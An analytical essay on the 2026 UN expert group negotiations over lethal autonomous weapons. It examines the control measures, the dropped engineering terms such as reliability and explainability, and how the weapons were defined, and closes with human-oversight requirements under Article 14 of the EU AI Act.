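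An inspector could check much of this restriction by reading the list of target types in the weapon's software. "T-72 tank" would pass and "bus" would fail, and two inspectors would seldom disagree about an entry. The test is also reasonably valid, since a tank is much less likely than a bus to have become a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes. Reading the list would not reveal a sensor that mistakes a tractor for a tank, so someone would have to test the sensor separately.

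The December 2025 draft had already weakened the wording by referring to "military objects" without the words "by nature". The ICRC treated this as the same restriction, but a less sympathetic reader could have argued that a bus is a military object while it is carrying soldiers. The July 2026 draft left the restriction out. In an August working paper, and again during the session, the ICRC asked the group to restore it.

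### What a tester could still measure

Much of the list was still under discussion in the final week. Several items describe a property that a tester can record with ordinary equipment.

| Measure | What a tester could record | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Minutes from activation to shutdown | The maximum |
| Geographical area | Square kilometres; any crossing of the boundary | The maximum |
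| Number of engagements | A count | The maximum, and what counts as one engagement |
| Types of target | The list loaded into the software | Which types are acceptable |
| Only people change targets and mission parameters | A log of each change and who made it | Which changes are large enough to matter |
| Deactivation | Seconds from command to stop | How fast is fast enough |
| A person assesses the legal obligations | Whether someone did so, and what information they had | Whether the assessment was any good |
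| Users can anticipate the effects | Predicted effects against actual ones in trials | How close the match must be |

Most measures in the table name a property and suggest evidence for it, but do not specify what result would count as a failure. Governments could set numerical thresholds later without changing the text, and each could set different ones.

The limit on the number of engagements fared worse than the other limits. The December text covered how many engagements a weapon can undertake on its own, but the chair's suggestions left this out. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC rightly thought it did not duplicate the limits on area and time. A munition that spends ten minutes over one square kilometre could destroy a single radar or forty vehicles. The area and time are the same in both cases, but the harm a commander should expect is very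 different.

In December, the text required states to keep effects under control "by limiting or otherwise restricting" the operation. By the final session, as the ICRC pointed out, some of the measures required only that users be *able* to limit or restrict it. This wording allows a reliable test of the equipment but a poor test of how people use it, because a weapon with a timer would pass even if its crew never set the timer.

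A somewhat better test would have commanders write down their own limits on area, duration and number of engagements before each launch, and have someone compare these with the weapon's log afterwards. A weapon that crossed its boundary or flew past its time limit would fail, however control is defined. The test requires no international agreement on the limits. Its weakness is that a commander who writes down "500 kilometres, 30 days" will rarely fail. But the figures would be on record, so a lawyer or a court could later ask why they were so large.

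The rule on mission parameters comes closest to having its own pass/fail test. A weapon fails if its software changes the target list in flight without a person's approval. However, the drafters limited the rule to some changes, using the qualifier "significantly" in December and "material" in September. A tester can find every change in the log but needs a lawyer to decide which ones count.

### Türkiye's statement for the record

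By the evening of 4 September the group had agreed on most paragraphs, but not all. The chair suspended the formal meeting, called everyone back for half past seven and stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing its official date. So EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption to 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

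Shortly before the break, Türkiye's delegate read out a statement for the record, which appears in the United Nations transcript. Such a statement lets a government join a consensus without accepting how others interpret the text. It doesn't change the text or require other delegations to agree. Türkiye had prepared the statement for after the adoption but took the chance to deliver it earlier.

Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, did not rule out functions, including navigation and self-protection, that a weapon performs on its own within parameters a person had authorised beforehand.

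Türkiye treated the stronger verbs in the same way. It understood "must" to reflect only the duties that each state already has. This matters in practice because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and on reviews of new weapons. Türkiye named six paragraphs as examples of such "must" clauses, including the one on legal reviews. The list was not meant to be complete, and it did not include paragraph 36, which contains the control measures.

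A control requirement adds something to existing law only if at least one weapon, or one way of using it, could comply with that law and still fail the requirement. Under Türkiye's reading, no weapon or use could do so. An assessor who finds that a Turkish weapon lacks human control would still have to prove a breach of some other rule, and could have proved that breach without the control requirement.

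Türkiye also said that nothing in the report should oblige a state to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Governments have understandable reasons to protect these, but an outside assessor checking whether software can change its own target list would probably start with the code.

The ICRC agrees with Türkiye that the clause sets no new standard. It told the group that control over effects follows from existing rules, which require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. The ICRC concluded that the measures are a mandatory minimum, while Türkiye concluded that the words add nothing to states' existing obligations. They disagree about how much control existing law requires, but both can avoid that question by saying that the clause sets "no new standard".

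Such a statement has modest formal weight. The September report isn't a treaty, and even in interpreting a treaty, one party's statement counts as part of the context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The chair promised only to record the statement, not to endorse it, and nobody came forward when he asked for further speakers. The statement's practical weight may be greater, because anyone who later argues that all the parties agreed to a demanding standard of human control will have to explain why one of them said the opposite in writing on the day of the agreement.

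The agreement also left the question open for national governments. Two months later, a member of the German parliament asked when a person's part in a decision to use force amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. The parliamentary research service's paper on the matter, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), examines criteria such as understanding of the system, predictability and an effective means of intervening, and treats weapons that have lost their data link as a special case.

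### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. The convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, had to decide what to do with the group's work. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 70 of them parties to the convention. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

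Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. A protocol to the convention would bind the states that join it.

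The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into Saturday. The parties agreed to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

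The control clause is harder to settle because delegates don't yet know whether they are writing a treaty or a voluntary code. A government that might accept a two-hour limit in a voluntary code could refuse the same limit in a treaty, so it has a reason to keep the wording loose until the legal form is decided.

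## Why predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability left the text

Four of the words that the expert group cut from its report in September 2026 came from engineering: "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Several governments objected that the words had no agreed meaning, at least in law. But testers can put a number on three of them, which would seem a reason to keep them in a report on what control requires.

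### What each term means to an engineer

A delegate from Nottingham University read out definitions of all four terms on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Reliability is the probability that a weapon functions correctly. Predictability is the ability to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. Traceability means that someone records and keeps the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and can reconstruct them later. Explainability means that people can understand those inputs, outputs and behaviour. The definitions didn't include tests, but it isn't hard to supply one for every term except explainability.

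| Term | One way to measure it | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failures per 100 engagements under stated conditions | What counts as a failure |
| Predictability | Gap between what the crew forecast and what the weapon did, in scenarios it had not met before | Who forecasts, and who picks the scenarios |
| Traceability | Share of past engagements that an outside team can reconstruct from the records alone | How detailed a reconstruction must be |
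| Explainability | No accepted measure | What the explanation is for |

A weapon can be reliable or predictable without being both. A sensor that mistakes every tractor for a tank is unreliable, but a crew that knows about the fault can predict what it will do. A munition might reliably strike a lawful target, in 99 trials out of 100, even though nobody can say beforehand which of six radars it will hit.

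Weather forecasters have a standard way to score predictions, the Brier score, and a test range could borrow it:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here N is the number of scenarios, p_i is the probability the crew gave that the weapon would attack in scenario i, and o_i is 1 if it attacked and 0 if it didn't. A perfect crew scores 0, and a crew that answers "50%" every time scores 0.25. A crew that is always 90% confident and is right nine times in ten scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

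That looks good, but how good it is depends on the scenarios. If the weapon attacks in 95% of them, a crew that knows only this figure can answer "95%" every time and score 0.0475. A tester therefore has to compare the crew's score with that baseline, for the same reason that Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Even a good score is little evidence of how well the crew would predict the weapon's behavior in conditions that nobody thought to include.

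Explainability is harder to test because researchers have several candidate measures, which can give different results. A tester could check whether people forecast the system's next output better after reading the explanation, though this mostly measures predictability again. The tester could also check whether the explanation matches the computation that produced the output, or ask users whether the explanation satisfies them. Users might be satisfied by a short, plausible story that has little to do with the computation, so two competent laboratories using different measures could reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon.

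### In and out of the drafts

| Version | Which of the four terms it contained | Where this is documented |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, still under discussion in early 2025 | All four | Article 36 |
| 18 December 2025 | None | GGE on LAWS |
| July 2026 draft report | All four, with "adequately" before "predictable and reliable" | ICRC |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | All four, without "adequately" | United Nations |
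| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | "Adequately reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" | United Nations |
| Final report | None | Human Rights Watch |

When Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore the old wording, it quoted the requirement that states ensure a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. A similar sentence in the December 2025 draft requires that those people be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately. The new sentence keeps most of the predictability requirement in different words but loses much of the other three.

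The chair may have seen the December cut as an editorial change. He told observers in January that he had streamlined that part of the text to avoid duplication, but Acheson reports no explanation for the missing terms. Some participants asked for them to be restored.

The last deletion has no public explanation either. On the afternoon of 3 September, "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" were still in the draft. The chair set aside the paragraph containing them because it needed more work, and the parties finished the text in informal meetings. The terms don't appear in the United Nations transcript for 4 September, and Human Rights Watch doesn't say which states insisted on this cut. The most likely reasons are the ones governments had given over the previous two days.

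### The debate of 2 and 3 September

Russia's delegate told the United Nations meeting that he still didn't understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. Russia could not easily accept a text that merely mentioned the terms, but it offered to help define them. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". It said these two terms were not specific to humanitarian law and had no common interpretation, and it did not know what they would require of weapon designers.

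Israel also objected to "explainable" and "traceable". It disliked the chair's August change, which extended predictability from a weapon's operation to its effects, because it thought this suggested more certainty than the law demands. China asked the group to delete every term except "reliable", arguing that international rules should not reach too far into domestic affairs.

The British delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although technical people used them widely. According to the United Nations transcript, "traceable" concerned her most. A lawyer might take it to mean that investigators can trace an attack to an accountable person. Engineers generally mean that they can reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Engineers could therefore have a complete log of a system without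 investigators being able to tell who was to blame for an attack.

A one-sentence definition would have removed this ambiguity. Britain instead suggested referring only to explainability, which would have kept the term that has no accepted measure and dropped one that a tester can check. The chair's draft the next morning dropped explainability and kept the term that a tester can check.

Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping all four terms. Under the paragraph on control, people are to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether its use will be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and their judgement is meaningful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as anticipated (reliability). After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who should answer for it. The ICRC called the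 four terms "bridging concepts" between the technology and the law.

Peru defended the terms as key to compliance with humanitarian law, and Mexico said they helped make human control and accountability possible. When the United States proposed on 3 September to delete the whole subparagraph, Peru replied that it would ask for "explainable" back if others wanted to cut more. Ukraine defended only predictability and reliability. Its delegate called the wording "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user of a weapon would want both.

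None of the objectors opposed "reliable" specifically. Britain's remark about legal meaning did not cover it, China wanted to keep it, and the United States had proposed moving reliability into the paragraph on testing. It still disappeared from the text, apparently because it shared a subparagraph with words that governments did oppose.

### What "adequately" adds

The chair removed "adequately" in August because some delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye answered that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or for any complex system. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" in the text. The chair's revised draft of 3 September restored "adequately" only before "reliable", so Türkiye asked again for a qualifier before "predictable". Pakistan then said it was open to one, since it was not asking for absolute predictability.

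The supporters of a qualifier had good reason to want one, because every weapon fails sometimes. An unqualified demand for reliability either rules out every weapon or leaves the acceptable failure rate unstated. But "adequately" doesn't specify that rate either. Two ministries could find the same 2% failure rate in a weapon, disagree about whether it was adequately reliable, and both say they had followed the text.

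Australia's version was more useful because it called for systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep their effects within the law. Assessors can test a system against those purposes, and they can judge reliability the same way. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong object in 2% of its engagements, and its mistakes are independent. Over 40 engagements, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. That might be acceptable in an empty desert, where the wrong object is probably a rock, but it would be much harder to defend beside a village. Assessors would still disagree about cases in between, but only about whether a known risk is acceptable.

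A qualifier can therefore make a term usable if the term already has a scale, because governments can agree on the property now and set the threshold later. A qualifier helps much less with "explainable", which has no accepted measure. France reasonably argued that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. But without a measure, nobody can say how far a given weapon falls short of total explainability, or whether the gap is too large.

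A ministry may call whatever it has built "adequate", but a critic could still ask what failure rate it found and why that rate was good enough. Now that the term is gone, the ministry has less reason to produce a figure.

### Whether a missing legal meaning justified deletion

A government that accepts an undefined word can't be sure what it has promised, and another government or a court may later give the word a meaning the first government dislikes. India's complaint that it didn't know what designers would have to do was fair.

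Another argument was that the text did not need the labels. Utrecht University's delegate accepted that the uncertainty about their meaning was a valid concern, and told the United Nations meeting that spreading their substance through the text would be more fruitful. The text already contained much of that substance. The ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate covered predictability. The paragraphs on testing and on biased data covered much of reliability, and a duty to ensure people can understand a weapon's capabilities and limits covered explainability.

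Traceability was the least covered of the four terms. Utrecht proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them "recount and review the functioning" of a weapon. An inspector could check this by asking for the log of a particular flight, without settling what "traceable" means. Utrecht wanted the sentence in the paragraph on investigating incidents, but the next day's draft removed that paragraph's references to investigation and reporting, as Britain pointed out.

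Still, the lack of an existing legal meaning is a weak reason to delete a term, because rules for a new technology will need some words that older law lacks. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Pakistan made this point in March, arguing that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges, whatever words humanitarian law has used before. Ireland added in September that the convention's own protocol on mines contains engineering parameters that general humanitarian law does not clearly prescribe.

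The group could also have defined the terms, which had been in and out of the drafts for almost two years. Russia, one of the objectors, had offered to work on definitions, though it is unclear whether it would have accepted any. Nottingham University's definitions arrived only a day before the deadline, and no delegation took them up that afternoon. They needed work, since they explained predictability as "reliably anticipating" what a weapon does, which depends on reliability, another of the terms. But they would have given the delegates something specific to correct.

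Some governments also use these words in their own principles for military AI. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven sets of principles and measures that bear on military AI. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020, including "reliable" and "traceable", so the United States asked the group to delete words that it applies to its own armed forces. NATO's 2021 list includes reliability and pairs explainability with traceability.

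This isn't an outright contradiction, because the principles are not legally binding and a government may be happy to follow a standard that it doesn't want other states to enforce. But the principles do weaken the claim that the words are too unclear to use. None of the seven sets has a separate principle of predictability, although that term has the closest link to what humanitarian law already requires.

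### "Material" in place of "substantially"

The 3 September draft, which dropped "explainable", also replaced "substantially" and similar words with "material". One affected rule covers when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The December 2025 draft required a new review after changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By August 2026 the threshold was a "substantial impact".

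New Zealand considered this circular, because a government may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. It suggested covering any change that "may affect" those functions, or using "material impact". Britain also proposed "material", which it considered more familiar to legal reviewers, and Ireland, Belgium and Mozambique were open to the change. In the United Nations transcript, the chair gave technical clarity as his own reason and did not mention reviewers' familiarity with the term.

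New Zealand's objection applies equally to "material", since a reviewer must still examine new software before deciding whether the change matters. But the word may come with an established body of practice. Reviewers who have already sorted many modifications by whether they needed a second look will probably agree on the next one, which would make the rule more reliable without a new definition. Nobody in the debate offered evidence that reviewers agree, though it would be easy to collect by having ten of them separately judge the same fifty modifications.

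The United States proposed a different threshold, based on the result of the earlier review. A government would review the weapon again if a change could make it unlawful in all circumstances, or could "substantially change" the circumstances in which its use is lawful. This wording brings back the vague adverb "substantially", but it specifies what the change must affect. Brazil thought it might offer a way forward.

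A term may be more likely to last when the people checking the text already apply it in their own profession. In Geneva they were largely diplomats and lawyers, which could explain why "material" was still in the draft a day before adoption, while the group cut "reliable" even though engineers have measured reliability for decades. One case can't establish this, because the terms also differed in the burden they imposed. "Material" adjusted a threshold inside rules that were already in the draft. The four engineering terms set out properties that every autonomous weapon should have, and several governments were resisting anything that went beyond existing law. A fairer comparison would need a lawyers' term that imposed a new burden, or an engineers' term that didn't.

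A term can also be familiar in some countries but not others. On 3 September Russia asked the group to remove "rules of engagement" from a list of examples of guidance for personnel. This is a standard military term for orders on when troops may use force, but Russia's delegate said that Russian practice had no such concept and used other documents instead. The chair replied that an overwhelming majority of the parties did have it, but he left the paragraph open.

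## How the talks defined an autonomous weapon

The rules in the September 2026 report apply only to lethal autonomous weapon systems, so making them stricter would not affect weapons outside that category. Suppose a rule required every autonomous weapon to stop within two seconds of a command, but the definition covered only weapons that find targets with no human input. The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example would be exempt from the rule because a person chose the type of radar it targets.

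France's delegate reminded the United Nations meeting on 31 August 2026 that a weapon excluded from the definition must still comply with humanitarian law. Exclusion would therefore exempt it only from whatever the new rules add. Norway still argued for starting with a broad definition, because narrowing it once the rules take shape is easier than widening it.

The text uses the term "characterization", although several delegates also spoke of a working definition. Pakistan explained the difference to the United Nations meeting, saying that a characterization describes which systems the group is discussing and does not by itself prohibit anything. The distinction was lost in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, which reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons.

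### The December 2025 version

The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks".

The text does not define the three tasks. In ordinary usage, a weapon identifies a target when it recognises that an object fits a description, selects it when it picks that object to attack, and engages it when it uses force. The weapon must be able to do all three, so the definition excludes a sensor that only points out tanks to a gunner, because it uses no force, and a missile that flies to fixed coordinates, because it does not recognise what it hits.

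Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair did not put "identify" back beside "select and engage" until this version. Norway later described accepting it as a cumulative condition, required in addition to the other two, as "a big concession". A bill in the US Congress says "identify, select, or engage" instead, so on a literal reading one task would be enough. An armed drone that can recognise targets but leaves selecting and engaging them to its pilot would fall under the bill but not the UN text.

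Under the phrase about execution, human involvement counts only if it happens while the weapon is carrying out its tasks. Someone who approves each strike intervenes during that time, but a crew that programs and launches a munition has finished before the tasks begin. An operator who watches and can veto a strike but never does hasn't intervened either, at least on a literal reading.

Three sub-paragraphs adjust the boundary of the category. Under A, a system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Otherwise almost every weapon would be excluded, since somebody always decides what it should target. Under B, a system still counts if a particular use damages objects or injures people without killing anyone. Sub-paragraph C leaves governments free to change the characterisation later and to exclude certain types of system.

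### Which group of targets?

By the summer of 2026 the chair had rewritten the main sentence. It now ended "without intervention by a human operating the system" (quoted in Sari, 2026), which no longer tied the intervention to the execution of the three tasks. The bigger change was in sub-paragraph A, which now had two sentences. An inclusion sentence still counted a system as an autonomous weapon when a human being "designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. An exclusion sentence excluded a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets.

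Pakistan saw a problem with the word "group". Armed forces usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so "all tanks in this valley" might count as a group that the personnel had determined. The exclusion sentence would then cancel the inclusion sentence, and the characterisation would cover very few systems. Pakistan told the United Nations meeting that the characterisation would exclude the systems that had prompted the talks, such as a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time.

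The chair proposed "specific group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which makes it clearer that people must have chosen each member. Russia would not accept that word order, and the chair thought it made "group" superfluous, because the text could then refer to specific targets. Pakistan, Mexico, Austria and Switzerland were willing to drop "group" and write "specific target or targets", which would have removed the ambiguity without an explanation.

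Norway accepted the chair's wording after talks during a break, and explained its interpretation to the United Nations meeting. In its view, an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. But if an operator names three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, Norway would keep the system in the category, which is rather surprising because a person has chosen all three.

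### Lethal force and lethal purpose

Governments also disagreed about the word "lethal" in the weapon's name. According to the 2024 United Nations report, some thought it an important reference to what a system can do, while others objected that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word has no basis in humanitarian law.

Russia wanted the characterisation of an autonomous weapon to require "causing death to a person". Norway replied that nobody could then classify a weapon until they had seen the effects of its use. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea preferred "with lethal force", and the chair put this into a revised draft on 31 August. Panama's delegate asked the United Nations meeting what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. South Korea replied that the verb "can" resolves the apparent contradiction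 with sub-paragraph B. The system must be able to use lethal force, but it does not have to kill anyone to fit the characterisation.

That addresses Panama's concern but not that of Belgium, which worried about weapons with no lethal capability, such as some cyber weapons. Switzerland proposed "with force" and Brazil "with physical force". The choice probably matters less in practice than the time spent on it suggests, since most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill the people inside.

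China's proposal would have changed much more, by covering only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China thought that a test of lethal capability would also cover a device whose main job is to mark targets or light up a battlefield, because such a device might hit and kill someone. India and Israel wanted the milder "designed to".

The chair objected that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one, as with the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. Norway argued that design intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people. A munition built to destroy trucks would therefore be exempt, even if it found the trucks by itself and killed every driver.

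Capability is also easier to test than purpose. One successful trial on a test range shows that a weapon can find, pick and attack a target with nobody intervening. Evidence of purpose comes from design documents and sales brochures, which the maker writes. But it is much harder to show that a weapon lacks a capability. A hundred trials in which a drone waits for permission don't rule out a software mode in which it wouldn't. An inspector would therefore want to see the code, which Türkiye said no state should have to share.

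### What the chair put on the record

By the last day, 4 September, the central words were "is capable of". Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair reopened the formal meeting to record how it should be understood. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.

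He also settled Pakistan's question by defining a "specific group of targets" as one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system a category or class of targets and it determines which members to attack, it still counts as an autonomous weapon.

Suppose that in 2030 a government claims that its radar-hunting munition isn't an autonomous weapon because "military radars of this type" is a specific group of targets. The wording alone allows that argument, but the chair's statement rules it out fairly clearly. The statement also counters a manufacturer's argument that a weapon was designed only to hit equipment. It carries more weight than one government's view because the chair presented it as the understanding on which the whole group had proceeded, and nobody objected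 when he invited comments. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak, said it would not discuss the paragraph, though it later called the characterisation descriptive and open to future understandings.

Still, the chair's explanation is much weaker than treaty text. The report isn't a treaty, and a drafter who copied the paragraph into one would not automatically copy the explanation. Even if governments put the paragraph in a treaty, its negotiating history would be a supplementary aid under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Interpreters can use such history to confirm a meaning, or to find one when the ordinary reading is ambiguous, obscure or absurd. "Specific group of targets" is probably ambiguous enough to qualify, but a government could deny that. The UN's public transcript is also machine-made and carries a notice that it is not an official record. When the chair presented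 the report to a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week, he said the characterisation was meant to "withstand the test of time" but did not repeat his explanation of it.

### What "and" does to a category

In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China set out a separate list of characteristics for weapons that it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that take it beyond what people expected. On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics.

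Each added condition can only shrink the category. If each of the five applied to half of all designs, independently of the others, about 3% of designs would meet them all (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The real share is probably far lower, because hardly any commander would want a weapon that met all five. A weapon that attacks regardless of target is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and humanitarian law already prohibits it. The manufacturer of such a weapon could keep it out of the category by adding an off switch, even if the weapon still chose all its own targets.

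The list also fits badly with the UN characterisation, which counts a system as autonomous only if it identifies and selects targets. A weapon that strikes regardless of target seems to do little selecting, so a ban that applied only to weapons meeting both descriptions might cover nothing.

South Africa's proposed definition had a similar problem. It required a system to "positively identify" its target to count as an autonomous weapon. Norway told the United Nations meeting that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything reliably, which are a greater cause for concern. A requirement for accuracy belongs in the rules for autonomous weapons, because putting it in the definition would exempt inaccurate weapons from those rules.

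A ban based on a narrow list wouldn't affect the weapons that armies are buying now, but there is a reasonable case for it. Governments can agree to ban something that none of them plans to build, and the ban might stop somebody from building it later. China also warned that too broad a scope would hold back future technology, although it accepted that too narrow a scope leaves loopholes.

In an exclusion, "and" has the opposite effect. Brazil was worried about a munition that is aimed at one specific target but can circle for hours or days before striking, by which time the surroundings may have changed completely. It proposed that a system should be excluded only if personnel also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. If T means that people determined the target and C that they determined the circumstances, a system then escapes only when both hold. It stays in the category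 whenever

not (T and C) = (not T) or (not C)

so a single missing element is enough to keep it in. Türkiye's delegate made the same point in words at the United Nations meeting and opposed the change because a narrower exit would leave more weapons inside. The chair had tried "the moment of engagement", but Britain pointed out that nobody determines the exact moment for mines, loitering munitions or even precision-guided munitions.

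Singapore suggested that personnel need only "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". Brazil objected that operators could meet this requirement without knowing the actual circumstances. The chair's statement of 4 September did not mention time or circumstances, so it does not help with weapons that wait before attacking.

### Four weapons under three definitions

Four invented but fairly realistic weapons show how much depends on the choice of definition.

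- A naval mine lies on the seabed and explodes when it hears the engine of one type of warship.
- A ship's missile defence has an automatic mode in which it detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. The crew can switch it off or fire by hand.
- The radar-hunting munition searches a 20-kilometre square for up to two hours, and the crew can recall it unless the enemy jams the radio.
- A drone follows a vehicle that its pilot has chosen on a screen, and later strikes it without a further command. It cannot switch to another vehicle.

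| Weapon | December 2025 text | September 2026, as the chair explained it | China's five characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | In | In | Out |
| Ship's missile defence | In | In | Out |
| Radar-hunting munition | In | In | Out |
| Drone following a chosen vehicle | Unclear | Out | Out |

China's list excludes all four because none learns and none attacks regardless of target. An off switch or a radio link would also be enough to exempt the missile defence and, at least while the link works, the munition. China's August 2026 wording would also exclude all four, since none is designed primarily to kill people.

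The mine counts as an autonomous weapon under both UN texts because it recognises a type of ship and picks which one to destroy. An old contact mine, which explodes when anything touches it, would probably not count, because it identifies nothing, although it is more dangerous to fishing boats.

Several governments would dispute the verdict on the missile defence. According to the United Nations report, they told the Secretary-General that such systems are defensive, follow deterministic rules and have operated for decades without legal controversy. Czechia raised a similar concern in Geneva. Norway saw no harm in including these systems, because they raise no particular concerns about human control. Norway's answer is good as long as missile defences can easily meet the rules. If a later rule required a person to approve every engagement, the governments that objected would be right to want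 an exemption.

Whether the munition counts as an autonomous weapon under the 2026 definition depends on the chair's statement. If "specific group of targets" could mean every radar of one type, the munition would fall outside the definition, and the main rules would no longer apply to the kind of weapon Pakistan described.

It is unclear whether the drone falls under the December text's definition, because two parts of the text support different answers. The pilot selected the vehicle, which suggests that the drone is outside the definition, but a lock on one vehicle might be only a target parameter, and setting parameters doesn't exclude a system. The 2026 exclusion sentence does exclude the drone, even if it follows the vehicle for six hours and then strikes it outside a school, which is the kind of case Brazil had in mind.

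Now suppose a software update lets the drone choose vehicles by itself. It is then capable of all three tasks, so it belongs in the category. But when the pilot picks the vehicle, the exclusion sentence seems to exclude the drone again, because that sentence depends on what people do in a particular attack. A lawyer who reviews the drone before purchase can establish what it is capable of, but not who will choose its targets. The safest course would be to treat it as an autonomous weapon from the start, though the chair's explanation doesn't clearly require that.

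## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and Korean law

Unlike the UN report on autonomous weapons, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding. It also provides a procedure for writing the tests that its own text leaves out. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of the high-risk ones. The Act would not cover the radar-hunting munition, because it exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

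High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those for toys and medical devices. Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 does not apply directly to products under some of these laws, including cars and aircraft. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, and it can limit requirements such as human oversight in those cases.

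### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. The article does not specify how far those risks must fall.

Most of the duty belongs to the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support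 them.

The provider must supply the system in a form that lets these people do five things. A sixth requirement applies only to remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to pick out a face in a crowd.

| Requirement | Could a tester apply it as it stands? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | No | How much understanding is enough, and how to examine it |
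| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | No | Any observable sign of awareness |
| Interpret its output correctly | Where a correct reading exists | A pass mark |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, for the function itself | Whether anybody uses it |
| Stop it in a safe state | Mostly | A time limit, and which state is safe |
| Two people confirm each biometric identification | Mostly | How separately they must work |

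The article requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do the first five, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could comply even if the bank's staff never override anything. That is fair to the provider, which doesn't employ the staff, but a test of the product therefore can't establish that oversight happens.

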